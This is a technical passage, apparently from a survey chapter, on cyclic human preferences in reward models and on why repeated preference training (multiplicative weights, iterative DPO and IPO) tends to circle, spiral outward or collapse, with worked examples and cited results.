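Dong and colleagues measure the misfit using log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), which under the Bradley–Terry model equals the difference between two outputs' scores. These differences add up to zero around any loop of outputs. In the A, B, C matrix, the log-odds around the cycle are 2.20, 2.20 and 1.39, which add up to 5.78 instead of zero, so no choice of scores can match all three.

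The sum can also differ from zero without a cycle. In the previous section's example of a judge with probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, it is about 2.4. A score can rank that judge's preferences correctly but cannot match the probabilities exactly. A more flexible model can therefore fit better than Bradley–Terry even on data with no cycles.

Reward models may also lose information before they assign any score, by representing two different responses in nearly the same way. Dong and colleagues prove that the loss above the best achievable value is the sum of two terms, one for distinctions that the representation erases and one for the remaining preferences that no score can fit.

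In one example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 2/3. If a representation records only a single feature that the first and third responses share, the model cannot tell those two apart. The first beats the second 2/3 of the time and the third beats it 1/3 of the time, which averages to one half. Every comparison then looks like a tie, and constant scores fit the ties perfectly. A representation that distinguishes all three responses loses no information, but the cycle remains in the comparisons the model has to fit.

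Under mild conditions, a lower bound on the first term falls as the representation gets richer, while a lower bound on the second rises. In experiments on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers, the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. So a larger reward model won't necessarily handle cyclic data better if it still outputs a single score.

### Models that can represent a cycle

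The simplest alternative is a pairwise preference model, which reads the prompt and both responses together and predicts which response people prefer. It can represent any preference matrix. But *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that comparing all pairs among K responses requires on the order of K² model calls, and that the prediction changes with the order of the two responses. Shuffling the order during training reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

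Their general preference model instead reads each response once and gives it a vector. The vector's coordinates come in pairs, so we can picture the response as a point in each of k separate planes. If a_m(i) and b_m(i) are the coordinates of response i in plane m, the model predicts

P(i, j) = σ(s(i, j)), where s(i, j) = Σ_m λ_m [a_m(i) b_m(j) − b_m(i) a_m(j)].

The weights λ_m depend on the prompt. Swapping i and j reverses the sign of s (skew-symmetry), so the two predictions always add up to 1 and the order of the responses has no effect. If there is one plane and every response has b = 1, the formula reduces to a difference between two scores, so Bradley–Terry is a special case. With enough planes, the model can represent any preference matrix whose entries lie strictly between 0 and 1.

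When the vectors lie in a single plane, the bracket equals the product of their lengths and the sine of the angle from i to j, so a response beats those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. Three vectors of length 1 can fit the A, B, C matrix exactly. B sits about 108 degrees anticlockwise from C, and A about 108 degrees anticlockwise from B, which leaves about 143 degrees from A back to C. With λ = 2.3, the formula gives 0.9 for C over B, 0.9 for B over A and 0.8 for A over C.

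A single plane that represents a cycle cannot also represent a Condorcet winner above it. All the responses that a given response beats must lie within half a turn of it, but the members of a cycle surround the centre, so no response can beat them all. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* and show that two planes can be enough. They also argue that for any fixed number of planes, some cycles leave no room for a response that beats all their members. This is a serious weakness, since a cycle beneath a clear winner should not change what the policy learns.

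Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary score to the vectors:

s(i, j) = r(i) − r(j) + v(i)ᵀ W v(j),

where W is skew-symmetric. A high enough r puts an output above the whole cycle. The design follows a theorem by Balduzzi and colleagues, which splits any skew-symmetric s into a transitive part and a cyclic part. The transitive score of an output is its average s against all outputs, and the cyclic part is whatever remains.

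For the A, B, C matrix with equal weights, the transitive scores are −0.27, 0 and 0.27. Removing them leaves an even cycle, in which each output beats the next one in the cycle with log-odds of 1.93, or a probability of about 0.87. The matrix therefore combines a weak ranking, with C on top, and a strong cycle. The ranking again depends on how the opponents are weighted, and putting most of the weight on A would move B to the top. Separating the ranking from the cycle keeps the cycle available to training methods that can use it, but doesn't determine where the cycle should be broken.

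### Do the measured gains come from cycles?

Models that can represent cycles clearly do better than single-score models on data built to contain them. Zhang and colleagues built cycles from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates responses on attributes such as honesty and helpfulness, by judging each pair in a triple of responses on a different attribute. Their model predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley–Terry models predicted 50% to 63% correctly. The upper figure is close to the limit of 67%, because a single score per response can correctly predict at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle.

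Huang and colleagues added a fourth response that beats the other three. The hybrid model and a two-plane general preference model first learned to recognise the winner, reaching about 75% accuracy, and then learned the cycle. The hybrid model finished the first stage faster and ended with higher accuracy. A one-plane model failed to learn the cycle. These tests show what the models can represent, but the researchers built the cycles into the data themselves.

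On ordinary benchmarks the gains are much smaller. Zhang and colleagues first reported a gain of 7.4 points on RewardBench, a test of reward models, when they built on the small model Gemma-2B. When Huang and colleagues retrained the models, the general preference model scored about the same as before, but Bradley–Terry scored almost five points higher, which cut the gain to 1.2. Most of the original gain therefore seems to have come from a weak baseline. Their results on the newer RewardBench 2 were:

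| Base model | Bradley–Terry | Best general preference model | Best hybrid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

Gains of about one point are hard to distinguish from noise. Three of the six categories in RewardBench 2 have fewer than 200 questions each, so each model's average score has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points, although comparing models on the same questions reduces the error in the difference. Huang and colleagues stress the hybrid model's lead on the 102 questions with several equally good answers, but with each base model, it beats the best rival by one question.

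Small design changes matter as much as the cyclic part. With Llama-3.1-8B and a two-plane cyclic part, removing the requirement that vectors have length 1 raised the average from 70.67% to 71.25%, higher than that of any complete version of the model.

The benchmarks contain no cycles to predict, so a single score could get every question right. RewardBench questions involve picking the better of two answers, and most RewardBench 2 questions involve picking the one good answer among four. Cycles in the training data might still distort a single score and make it less accurate on these questions. A model with a cyclic term could do better by avoiding that distortion, but its extra flexibility could produce the same gain. The cyclic term also contributes a ranking unless its vectors average to zero. In one trained model their average was about (0.13, −0.51), more than half the length of a single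 vector, so part of the "cyclic" term was acting as a second score.

Results from training policies on these models are mixed. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, policies trained with the general preference model won 48% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 44% with Bradley–Terry. But their answers were about 20% longer, and after a correction for length they won 38%, against 42%. In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues got their best length-corrected result, 44.75%, by changing the weights of the score and the cyclic part over three rounds of training. The cyclic part gets no weight in the first round, 29% of its normal weight in the second and 42% in the third, while the score gets extra weight throughout. In a separate test with preference models built on Llama, this schedule reached 41.9%, against 40.6% with normal weights and 38.7% when the cyclic part came first. If cycles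 were the main source of the gains, we would not expect training to work best when the cyclic part has less weight than normal.

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger gain, from 41.9% with a Bradley–Terry reward to 56.5%, also corrected for length. The paper credits the gain to treating the planes as separate aspects of quality, such as accuracy and safety, and rescaling each one so that the policy cannot improve its reward by exploiting a single aspect. That benefit does not require cycles. The method also averages each response's result in each plane over its comparisons with the other responses in its batch. If a batch contains equal numbers of three responses in an even cycle, every average is zero and the cycle has no effect on the update.

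So far the evidence favours flexibility over cycles as the explanation. A better test would use triples in which people had judged all three pairs, and compare these models with an equally flexible one that cannot represent a cycle.

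## Why simple learning rules circle instead of settling

A frozen score gives a policy a fixed target. Suppose instead that the judge compares each output with the policy's own current outputs. An output's payoff is then its win rate against the current policy,

u(i) = Σ_j P(i, j) π(j),

and it changes whenever the policy does. As the previous section showed, when one output dominates the comparisons, the output that beats it scores highest. Training then makes that output more common, and the target moves on to the next one in the cycle.

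The average payoff in self-play doesn't measure the learner's progress, because every policy, good or bad, has a win rate of exactly 1/2 against itself.

### The replicator equation

The simplest model of this learner comes from evolutionary biology, where it describes competing types in a very large population. Each output's share grows or shrinks in proportion to how far its payoff is from the average:

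dπ(i)/dt = π(i) [u(i) − 1/2].

If a policy gives A 20% of the time, B 50% and C 30%, the payoffs are 0.39 for A, 0.46 for B and 0.64 for C. C's payoff is 0.14 above the policy's average of 0.50, so C's share grows at a rate of 0.3 × 0.14 = 0.042, while A's falls at 0.022 and B's at 0.020.

Multiplicative weights is the version with finite steps. Each step sets

π_new(i) = π(i) exp(β u(i)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. As β shrinks towards zero, the path approaches a solution of the replicator equation. The formula is also the KL-penalised update from the standard pipeline, with the current policy as the reference and the current win rate as the score, which is why it matters for the repeated preference training in the next section.

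The replicator equation is also closely related to policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its expected payoff. A language model computes a number z(i), called a logit, for each output i and makes π(i) proportional to exp(z(i)). Under the replicator equation, each logit changes at the rate u(i) − 1/2. If we hold the opponent fixed at the current policy, an ordinary policy gradient changes each logit at the rate π(i) [u(i) − 1/2]. The natural policy gradient removes the extra factor π(i) because it measures steps by how much they change the policy rather than the logits. The result is exactly the replicator equation when every output has its own logit. In a real network, outputs share parameters, so the match is only approximate.

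The extra factor matters on a cycle because an output that has become rare will later be the best reply. If its probability is 1%, the ordinary gradient moves its logit at a hundredth of the natural gradient's speed. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates the problem with a guessing game in which the learner has to match an opponent who plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. Regret is the learner's shortfall against the best single option in hindsight. Multiplicative weights had nearly constant total regret, however long the game. When the learner was given a third option that always loses, the ordinary gradient's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

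Both methods circle in rock-paper-scissors. *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments* (2018) reports the same for a policy gradient based on regret.

### A distance that never changes

Let π* be an equilibrium that gives every output positive probability, such as 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11 in the example. No output can beat π* more than half the time. The outputs' win rates against π*, weighted by π*, average one half, so none can be below one half either. Every output therefore ties with π*, and so does every policy.

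If we divide the replicator equation by π(i), the left-hand side becomes the rate of change of log π(i). Multiplying by π*(i) and adding up over the outputs gives

d/dt Σ π*(i) log π(i) = Σ π*(i) u(i) − 1/2 = 0,

because Σ π*(i) u(i) is the win rate of π* against π, which is one half. The sum Σ π*(i) log π(i) therefore stays constant, and so does the KL divergence from π* to π. The policy moves, but never gets any closer to the equilibrium.

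With three outputs, the policies at a given KL distance from π* form a closed loop around it. The policy can't stop at any point on the loop, so it circles forever. A policy that starts at 20% A, 50% B and 30% C is at a distance of 0.12. On its loop, the shares of A and C each range from about 16% to 61%, and B's share ranges from about 10% to 52%.

The average over time behaves much better. Integrating the rate of change of log π(i) from time 0 to time T and dividing by T gives

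[log π_T(i) − log π_0(i)] / T = ū(i) − 1/2,

where ū(i) is output i's win rate against the average of all the policies so far. After one full lap, π_T equals π_0 and the left-hand side is zero for every output. Every output then ties with the average policy, which must therefore be the equilibrium.

The same equation also applies to incomplete laps. Since log π_T(i) is never positive, no output i can beat the average policy by more than log(1/π_0(i)) / T. In the example, the largest of these bounds is 1.6/T, so after 100 units of time the average policy's exploitability is at most 0.016. The last iterate has no such guarantee and is still circling at its original distance from the equilibrium. Regret guarantees for learning in games apply to the average policy, so a method can be proved to "converge to equilibrium" in this sense even if the policy being trained never settles.

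### More outputs and other learning rules

With more than three outputs, the policies at a fixed KL distance form a surface rather than a loop, and the path need not repeat exactly. It can still be Poincaré recurrent, meaning that it comes arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, prove that a large family of learning rules is recurrent in two-player zero-sum games. From almost every starting point, the players' strategies return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often. Under these rules, each player keeps a running total of every option's payoff and plays the mixture that maximises the expected total minus a convex penalty. The choice of penalty determines the rule, with negative entropy giving the replicator equation, and the two players can use different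 penalties. The theorem assumes that learning runs in continuous time, that each player sees the exact payoff of every option, including those not played, and that the game has an equilibrium that uses every option.

The proof tracks the differences between the running totals. Because a player's payoffs depend on the opponent's mixture but not directly on the player's own, the motion preserves volume, so a cloud of starting points can change shape but cannot shrink to a point. A conserved quantity like the one above keeps the differences bounded. Poincaré showed in 1890 that bounded, volume-preserving motion is recurrent.

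If no equilibrium uses every option, play moves towards the smallest set of options that contains all the equilibria, and wanders within that set. Play is certain to settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure. A preference game without ties has a single pure equilibrium when there is a Condorcet winner, so these rules find the winner if one exists.

This theorem covers almost every starting point, but that doesn't guarantee that it covers the training of one policy against itself. Self-play corresponds to two players who start with the same mixture, and such starting points are a negligible fraction of all pairs. Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, prove that under the replicator equation, self-play in a zero-sum game is recurrent if and only if some equilibrium uses every option. Otherwise, the options that no equilibrium uses die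 out. With three options and an equilibrium that uses all of them, every path except the equilibrium itself is a closed loop.

They illustrate the second case by adding a fourth option, fork, to rock-paper-scissors. If we rescale their payoffs to win rates, fork always loses to the other three, and rock, paper and scissors each win their usual matchup with probability 0.55. If all four options start with equal shares, the policy converges to the equilibrium of one third each for rock, paper and scissors, because their shares stay equal throughout. If the shares start slightly uneven, fork still disappears, but the shares of the other three end up circling. So learning can remove the bad outputs without settling on a mixture of the good ones.

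A member of the top cycle can also die out. An equilibrium can use every output only if every output ties with it. With an even number of outputs, this is possible only if the preference probabilities happen to balance exactly. If four outputs form a cycle and these probabilities don't balance, at least one output dies out, even though it beats another member of the cycle.

The circling can continue even when the game itself changes. Skoulakis, Fiez and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared*, study games whose payoffs respond to the population, for instance by rewarding options that have become rare. They treat the environment as additional players and show that the whole system is equivalent to the replicator equation in a larger fixed game. If that game is zero-sum, up to a rescaling of the players' payoffs, and has an equilibrium that uses every option, the system is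 again recurrent. The average behaviour converges to an equilibrium of the average game. The result assumes that the environment also follows a replicator equation, so it does not cover every changing judge.

### Finite steps spiral outward

The replicator equation moves the policy along the loop, but real training takes finite steps, which makes the problem worse. Each step moves the policy straight in the loop's current direction, and since the loop curves inward, the policy lands outside it.

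Jensen's inequality makes this precise. From the formula for multiplicative weights, one step changes the KL distance by

KL(π* ‖ π_new) − KL(π* ‖ π) = log Z − β Σ π*(i) u(i) = log Z − β/2,

where Z = Σ π(i) exp(β u(i)). The exponential function is convex, so the average of exp(β u(i)) is at least the exponential of the average of β u(i), which is β/2. Hence log Z is at least β/2 and the distance cannot fall. It stays the same only if all the payoffs are equal, which happens only at an equilibrium.

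The table follows the example with β = 5, a large value that makes the effect easy to see.

| Step | A | B | C | KL distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 0.12 |
| 1 | 10.2% | 36.3% | 53.5% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 9.1% | 12.6% | 78.3% | 0.43 |
| 3 | 20.1% | 2.8% | 77.1% | 0.57 |
| 4 | 49.8% | 0.7% | 49.5% | 0.76 |
| 6 | 93.3% | 1.8% | 5.0% | 1.13 |
| 8 | 57.5% | 42.2% | 0.3% | 1.48 |
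| 10 | 2.5% | 96.9% | 0.6% | 2.11 |
| 16 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 3.13 |

In the first step, the payoffs of 0.39, 0.46 and 0.64 multiply the three probabilities by e^1.95, e^2.3 and e^3.2 before renormalisation. C gains the most and soon dominates. A then takes over from C, B from A, and C from B. Each peak is higher than the last (78% for C, 93% for A, 97% for B and 99.7% for C). The changeovers also slow down because an output that has almost disappeared needs several steps to recover. A developer who looked only at steps 15 and 16 might conclude that training had converged on C.

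Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't reverse it. Each step increases the distance by roughly β²/2 times the variance of the payoffs. The first step adds 0.005 with β = 1 and 0.12 with β = 5. About five steps with β = 1 move the policy as far round the loop as one step with β = 5, but they increase the distance only about a fifth as much.

*Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proves that the policies move away from the equilibrium and towards the boundary, where some options have zero probability. The result also covers players with different step sizes, some decreasing step sizes and other penalties. But if the step sizes shrink fast enough, the total drift is finite. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so a step of size β adds at most β²/8 to the distance, and steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add at most about 0.21 in total. The policy then ends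 up circling at some fixed distance. It still does not approach the equilibrium, because no step reduces the distance.

Even after the policy moves to the boundary, an option that has nearly vanished can return. Independent work by Cheung (2018), *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, shows that if the only equilibrium uses every option and the steps are small enough, the probabilities of at least two options fall below any given threshold infinitely often, but keep rising back above a fixed level.

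Averaging also works less well with finite steps. The earlier argument now bounds the exploitability of the average policy by

log(1/p) / (βT) + β/8,

where p is the smallest starting probability and T is the number of steps. More steps shrink the first term but not the second, so the guarantee needs a small β as well as a long run. With β = 0.1, 1,000 steps from the example's starting policy are enough to bring the average's exploitability below 0.03. With β = 5 the bound is useless, though the average still does better than the individual policies. The first 16 policies average to 28% A, 34% B and 38% C, with an exploitability of 0.05, while the policy at step 16 has an exploitability of 0.30.

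With gradient descent, a related method, the average policy improves even if the step size stays fixed. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) analyzes this method in small zero-sum games. Each turn around the equilibrium adds a constant amount to the distance from it, measured in accumulated payoffs, and the time a turn takes is proportional to that distance. The number of turns therefore grows only as the square root of the number of steps. Total regret grows no faster than that, so regret per step falls to zero even though the policy keeps moving outward.

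A later section covers methods that remove the circling, including the optimistic version of multiplicative weights, which *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (2026) analyses.

### How noise makes options vanish

So far we have assumed exact win rates. In practice, the learner estimates them from a limited number of comparisons, and even errors that average to zero push the policy outward. This is again because log Z is convex in the payoffs, so random errors raise its average value.

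Even a policy that starts at the equilibrium can move away from it when payoffs are estimated from samples. Suppose the policy is exactly at 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11, but the learner estimates payoffs against a single sampled output, B. The estimated payoffs are then 0.1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.9 for C, instead of 0.5 for each. One step with β = 1 moves the policy to 23% A, 26% B and 51% C.

Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021), in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, analyse learners that update on the opponent's sampled action rather than the opponent's full mixed strategy. If an equilibrium uses every option, the policies leave its neighbourhood wherever they start, even at the equilibrium itself. In two-player games, the learners eventually spend almost all their time playing nearly pure strategies. This is stronger than the result for exact payoffs, which is only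 that some option becomes rare. It matches the outcome in which training jumps between extremes.

Making the steps smaller does not remove the effect if the noise persists. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) adds random shocks to the payoffs in continuous time, where there are no finite steps. In any game and at any noise level, every player comes close to a pure strategy in finite time. If play converges at all, it converges to a pure equilibrium, so it never settles in a game with only mixed equilibria. If a game has an equilibrium that uses every option, play without noise would keep returning close to where it started, but noise makes it drift towards the boundary on average.

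These learners can always recover a rare option, because multiplicative weights never makes a probability exactly zero. In a finite population, however, an option can disappear for good. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2009) describes a population of N individuals, each of which always plays rock, paper or scissors. At each step, one individual, chosen with probability proportional to its fitness, produces a copy that replaces an individual chosen at random. Once no rock players remain, rock cannot return, because every new individual is a copy of an existing one.

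A win pays 1, a tie pays 0 and a loss costs s. The parameter w, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly payoffs affect fitness. If s is less than 1, the replicator equation for an infinite population spirals inward and all three options survive. Random drift works against this, and it is stronger in small populations. The two effects balance at a critical population size, which Claussen and Traulsen (2008), in *Cyclic dominance and biodiversity in well-mixed populations*, originally calculated:

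N_c = 2 + 42 / (w (1 − s)).

With w = 0.5 and s = 0.5, the critical population size is 170. Smaller populations drift towards the boundary on average and soon lose options, while larger ones tend to return to the equal mixture.

The critical population size grows without limit as s approaches 1. The preference game is zero-sum, which corresponds to s = 1, so no finite population is large enough to stabilize the mixture. The mixture lasts longer in a larger population because the average outward drift per step is proportional to 1/N², where N is the population size. The review *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014) shows a simulated population of 200 spiralling erratically outward from the point where all three types coexist.

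The cycle breaks when the first output disappears. If A disappears, only B and C are left, and C will probably take over because it beats B. The likely survivor is the output that the first one to disappear would have beaten. Its survival depends on the order in which the others disappeared, so it isn't evidence of which output people like best.

A language model's probabilities never reach exactly zero, as shares in a population of individuals can, but training on sampled outputs cannot reinforce an output that never appears in a sample. In the example with β = 5, A's share falls to about 0.01% at step 13, so a batch of 1,000 samples would have only about a 9% chance of containing A. The updates in the table use A's payoff whether or not A is sampled. Without that information, A might never return.

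### People playing rock-paper-scissors

Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, tested whether people circle too. They divided 360 students at Zhejiang University into 60 groups of six, and each group played 300 rounds for money. In each round, a computer randomly paired the players within their group, and each player then saw only their own result and their opponent's choice. A loss paid nothing, a tie paid 1, and a win paid 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100, depending on the group. They left out one group whose members rarely changed their choice.

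On average the players chose rock 36% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 32%, close to the equilibrium of one third each. But the choices within a group tended to rotate from slightly too much rock to slightly too much paper, then scissors, then rock again. The replicator equation predicts this direction, since each option gives way to the one that beats it. The average speed was one lap every 32 to 56 rounds, depending on the payoff. Of the 59 groups, 48 had a net rotation in this direction, and the rotation was slightly faster in the second half of the game.

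The result supports circling more than it supports the replicator equation, which predicts that play spirals inward and settles when a win pays more than 2. Groups with those payoffs kept rotating at a similar speed. Wang and colleagues explain the rotation with a simpler rule. Players who won tended to repeat their choice, and when a win paid at least 2, players who lost tended to switch to the option that would have beaten their opponent. A model using only the measured probabilities of staying or switching after a win, a tie or a loss predicted speeds of 0.017 to 0.035 laps per round, close to those observed.

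In an earlier experiment, Cason and colleagues found persistent cycles when players could change their choice at any moment and saw what the whole population was doing, but little or no cycling when players chose in separate rounds. Wang and colleagues did find cycles with separate rounds, but these cycles were slow and irregular enough that a short experiment could easily miss them.

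## Repeated preference training of language models

Developers often repeat preference training for several rounds, and in each round the judge compares responses from the latest model. If the judge's preferences contain a cycle, the policy can circle as it does under multiplicative weights. Most pipelines include something that can damp the circling, such as a fixed reference policy or a share of older data.

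In the *COMAL* experiments, Liu and colleagues sampled five responses to each of about 10,000 prompts per round. A judge model picked the best and worst response to each prompt, and the language model trained on those pairs before moving on to the next 10,000 prompts. A reinforcement learning version of the loop sets each response's reward to its average probability of beating the other responses to the same prompt. This average estimates u(i), the response's win rate against the current policy.

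### A model of the loop

Chen and colleagues model the loop as a dynamical system, a fixed rule that turns each round's policy into the next. They use IPO because one round of it has an exact solution. If the comparisons come from a sampling distribution μ, the new policy is proportional to π_ref(i) exp(β Σ_j P(i, j) μ(j)). Over repeated rounds, the reference policy and the sampling distribution can both change with the policy, and two numbers between 0 and 1 describe how much.

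- α sets how far the reference follows the current policy. The reference in round t is proportional to π_t(i)^α π_ref(i)^(1−α). With α = 0 it never changes, and with α = 1 it is simply the previous round's policy.
- λ is the share of on-policy sampling. The comparisons come from μ_t = λπ_t + (1 − λ)π_0, where π_0 is a fixed source such as an older model.

One round then gives

π_{t+1}(i) ∝ π_t(i)^α π_ref(i)^(1−α) exp(β Σ_j P(i, j) μ_t(j)).

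With α = 1 and λ = 1, this is exactly multiplicative weights. Real pipelines often depart from this scheme. For example, when DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, it replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the reference stayed fixed between replacements and then changed abruptly.

The model also simplifies by covering a single prompt, giving every output its own adjustable probability, using exact preference probabilities, and assuming that each round finds the exact minimum of the loss.

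### When a cycle makes the policy unstable

Suppose B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each with probability 1/2 + a, and let π_ref and π_0 both be uniform. The uniform policy is then a fixed point of training because every output has a payoff of one half. To find out whether training can reach this point, we start slightly away from it and see whether the difference shrinks or grows.

Write π(i) = 1/3 + d(i), where the small differences d(i) add up to zero. One round changes them in three steps:

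1. The logarithm of π(i) differs from its uniform value by about 3d(i), and the moving reference carries over a fraction α of this, or 3αd(i).
2. The payoff of output i changes by λ Σ_j S(i, j) d(j), where S(i, j) = P(i, j) − 1/2, and the update multiplies this by β.
3. Turning the logits back into probabilities near the uniform policy divides everything by 3.

The result is

d_new = αd + (βλ/3) S d.

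For this cycle, the entries of S d for A, B and C are a[d(C) − d(B)], a[d(A) − d(C)] and a[d(B) − d(A)]. This vector is at right angles to d and √3·a times as long. S therefore has eigenvalues ±i√3·a on these differences, and the whole update has eigenvalues

α ± i aβλ/√3.

In other words, each round keeps a fraction α of the difference and adds a piece at right angles to it that is aβλ/√3 times as long. By Pythagoras, the squared length is multiplied by α² + a²β²λ²/3. The difference grows, and the uniform policy is unstable, when

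α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1.

In a symmetric cycle with α < 1, the uniform policy is the only possible fixed point. At any fixed point, outputs with higher payoffs must have higher probabilities, so the policy-weighted average payoff is above the unweighted average unless all payoffs are equal. Both averages are always one half in a symmetric cycle, so all payoffs must be equal, which happens only at the uniform policy.

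Chen and colleagues also prove that the policy converges from any starting point if

α + (βλ/2) ‖S‖ < 1,

where ‖S‖ is the largest factor by which S can stretch a vector. For the symmetric cycle this factor is √3·a. With a = 0.3, so that each output beats the next 80% of the time, the two conditions give these thresholds:

| α | Convergence guaranteed for βλ below | Instability proved for βλ above |
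|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.85 | 5.77 |
| 0.5 | 1.92 | 5.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 2.52 |
| 1 | No guarantee | 0 |

Between the two thresholds, policies that start close enough to the uniform policy converge to it, but the convergence theorem does not cover policies that start further away.

The parameters also determine how quickly the policy cycles. With α = 0, each round turns a small difference by 90 degrees, so a full cycle takes four rounds. With α = 0.9 and βλ = 3, each round turns it by 30 degrees and lengthens it by about 4%, so a full cycle takes 12 rounds. In the second case, a developer who stopped after three rounds would see only a quarter of a cycle, which could easily look like steady progress.

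Larger updates make the policy jump between outputs. With a = 0.3, α = 0 and βλ = 10, a policy that starts at 20% A, 50% B and 30% C gives C 66% of the time after one round, A 74% after the second, B 72% after the third and C 65% after the fourth. The fixed reference limits these swings. If α is below 1, the gap between two outputs' logits cannot stay above 2aβλ/(1 − α), which is 6 in this example, so no output disappears. With α = 1 there is no such limit, and the policy spirals towards the boundary as in the previous section.

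DPO behaves in the same way but becomes unstable at smaller values of βλ. It is unstable when α² + 16a²β²λ²/3 > 1, which is the same condition with β multiplied by four. The factor of four arises because the Bradley–Terry curve has a slope of 1/4 near a tie, so a difference of 0.01 in average win rate becomes a difference of about 0.04 in fitted score. With a = 0.3, instability begins at βλ = 1.44 for α = 0 and at 0.63 for α = 0.9.

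### What it takes to settle, and where

The convergence proof compares two runs that start from different policies. In each round, the moving reference carries over a fraction α of the difference between their logits. The rest comes from the update. Converting logits to probabilities shrinks the difference to at most half its size, S stretches it by a factor of at most ‖S‖, and the update multiplies it by βλ. The difference after a round is therefore at most α + βλ‖S‖/2 times the difference before it. If this factor is below 1, the two runs get closer every round, and all runs end at the same policy.

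This argument works for any preference matrix, but the guarantee weakens quickly as outputs are added. If nothing is known about the preferences among K outputs, the condition becomes α + βλ(K − 1)/4 < 1. With 1,000 outputs, βλ must be below about 0.004 even if the reference is fixed. The guarantee is more useful when most pairs are exact ties, because K − 1 can then be replaced by the largest number of untied opponents that any output has. The equivalent guarantee for DPO is stricter. With three outputs, it requires βλ to be below 1/36 even in the best case, which is far below the values at which instability is proved.

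A policy can converge without reaching the equilibrium of the preference game. With fully on-policy sampling, the fixed point is the equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty of weight τ = (1 − α)/β. On the A, B, C matrix with a uniform reference, α = 0 and β = 3, the policy is guaranteed to converge to about 32% A, 31% B and 37% C. An opponent that always gives C beats this policy 53% of the time. Lowering α or β makes training more stable, but it also increases τ and pulls the final policy towards the reference.

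### Collapse when preferences are transitive

The settings that make a policy circle when preferences are cyclic have a different effect when the outputs can be ranked. Suppose there are two outputs and people prefer the first 70% of the time. The first output's payoff is 0.2 higher than the second's whichever opponents they are compared with, so λ makes no difference. With β = 5, each round adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the first output's log-odds.

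If the reference is fixed and uniform, every round starts from log-odds of zero, and the policy gives the first output 73% of the time. With α = 0.9, each round adds 1 to 90% of the previous round's log-odds, which approach 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and the policy then gives the first output 99.995% of the time. With α = 1, the log-odds rise by 1 each round without limit. A different starting model does little to prevent this concentration on one output. If the original reference gives the first output only 10% of the time and α = 0.9, the final share is still about 99.96%.

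Chen and colleagues prove a general version for strongly transitive preferences in which each output does strictly better than the next-ranked one against at least one opponent. With α = 1 and some off-policy sampling, the policy converges to the top-ranked output, so its entropy (a measure of how spread out its probabilities are) falls to zero. With α below 1, the other outputs keep some probability, but their combined share can become extremely small when βλ/(1 − α) is large.

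This collapse is a success if the aim is to find the best response. But when opinion is split 70–30, the same loop produces a policy that almost never gives the response 30% of people preferred. Stable training is therefore not evidence that the policy reflects how people's preferences are divided.

### Simulations with HelpSteer ratings

Chen and colleagues tested these predictions on preference matrices built from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They chose four responses to each of 7,497 prompts. For every pair of responses, they picked one of the five attributes at random and set the preference probability to σ(s_i − s_j), where s_i and s_j are the two responses' ratings on that attribute.

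Comparing different pairs on different attributes creates the cycles, as in the triples that Zhang and colleagues built from UltraFeedback. If the researchers had used the same attribute for every pair of responses to a prompt, there would have been no cycles. The matrices show what the training rule does with cyclic preferences, but not how often people's overall preferences are cyclic.

The method produced 118 cyclic matrices and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. The researchers discarded the remaining 2,455, which were neither. They then applied the update formula to each matrix for 3,000 iterations, starting from a uniform policy, with half of the sampling on-policy. They did not train a language model in this experiment.

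On one cyclic matrix, the policy settled when α and βλ were low, but it kept oscillating with α raised to 0.9, or with α kept at 0.45 and βλ raised to 8. Across all 118 cyclic matrices, the average size of the oscillations, measured by how much each output's probability varied over time, increased with both α and βλ. At the higher settings, the results varied widely between matrices. Part of the reason may be that a matrix counted as cyclic if it contained any cycle, even one beneath a Condorcet winner, and such a cycle need not stop the policy from settling.

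On the strongly transitive matrices, raising either α or βλ brought the final policy's entropy close to zero. The simulations therefore support both predictions on matrices less symmetric than those in the proofs. The collapse result is based on many more matrices than the other result, and its preferences depend less on the random choice of attributes, because a strict ranking by one attribute would also be transitive.

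### Iterative IPO, SPPO and DPO on one cycle

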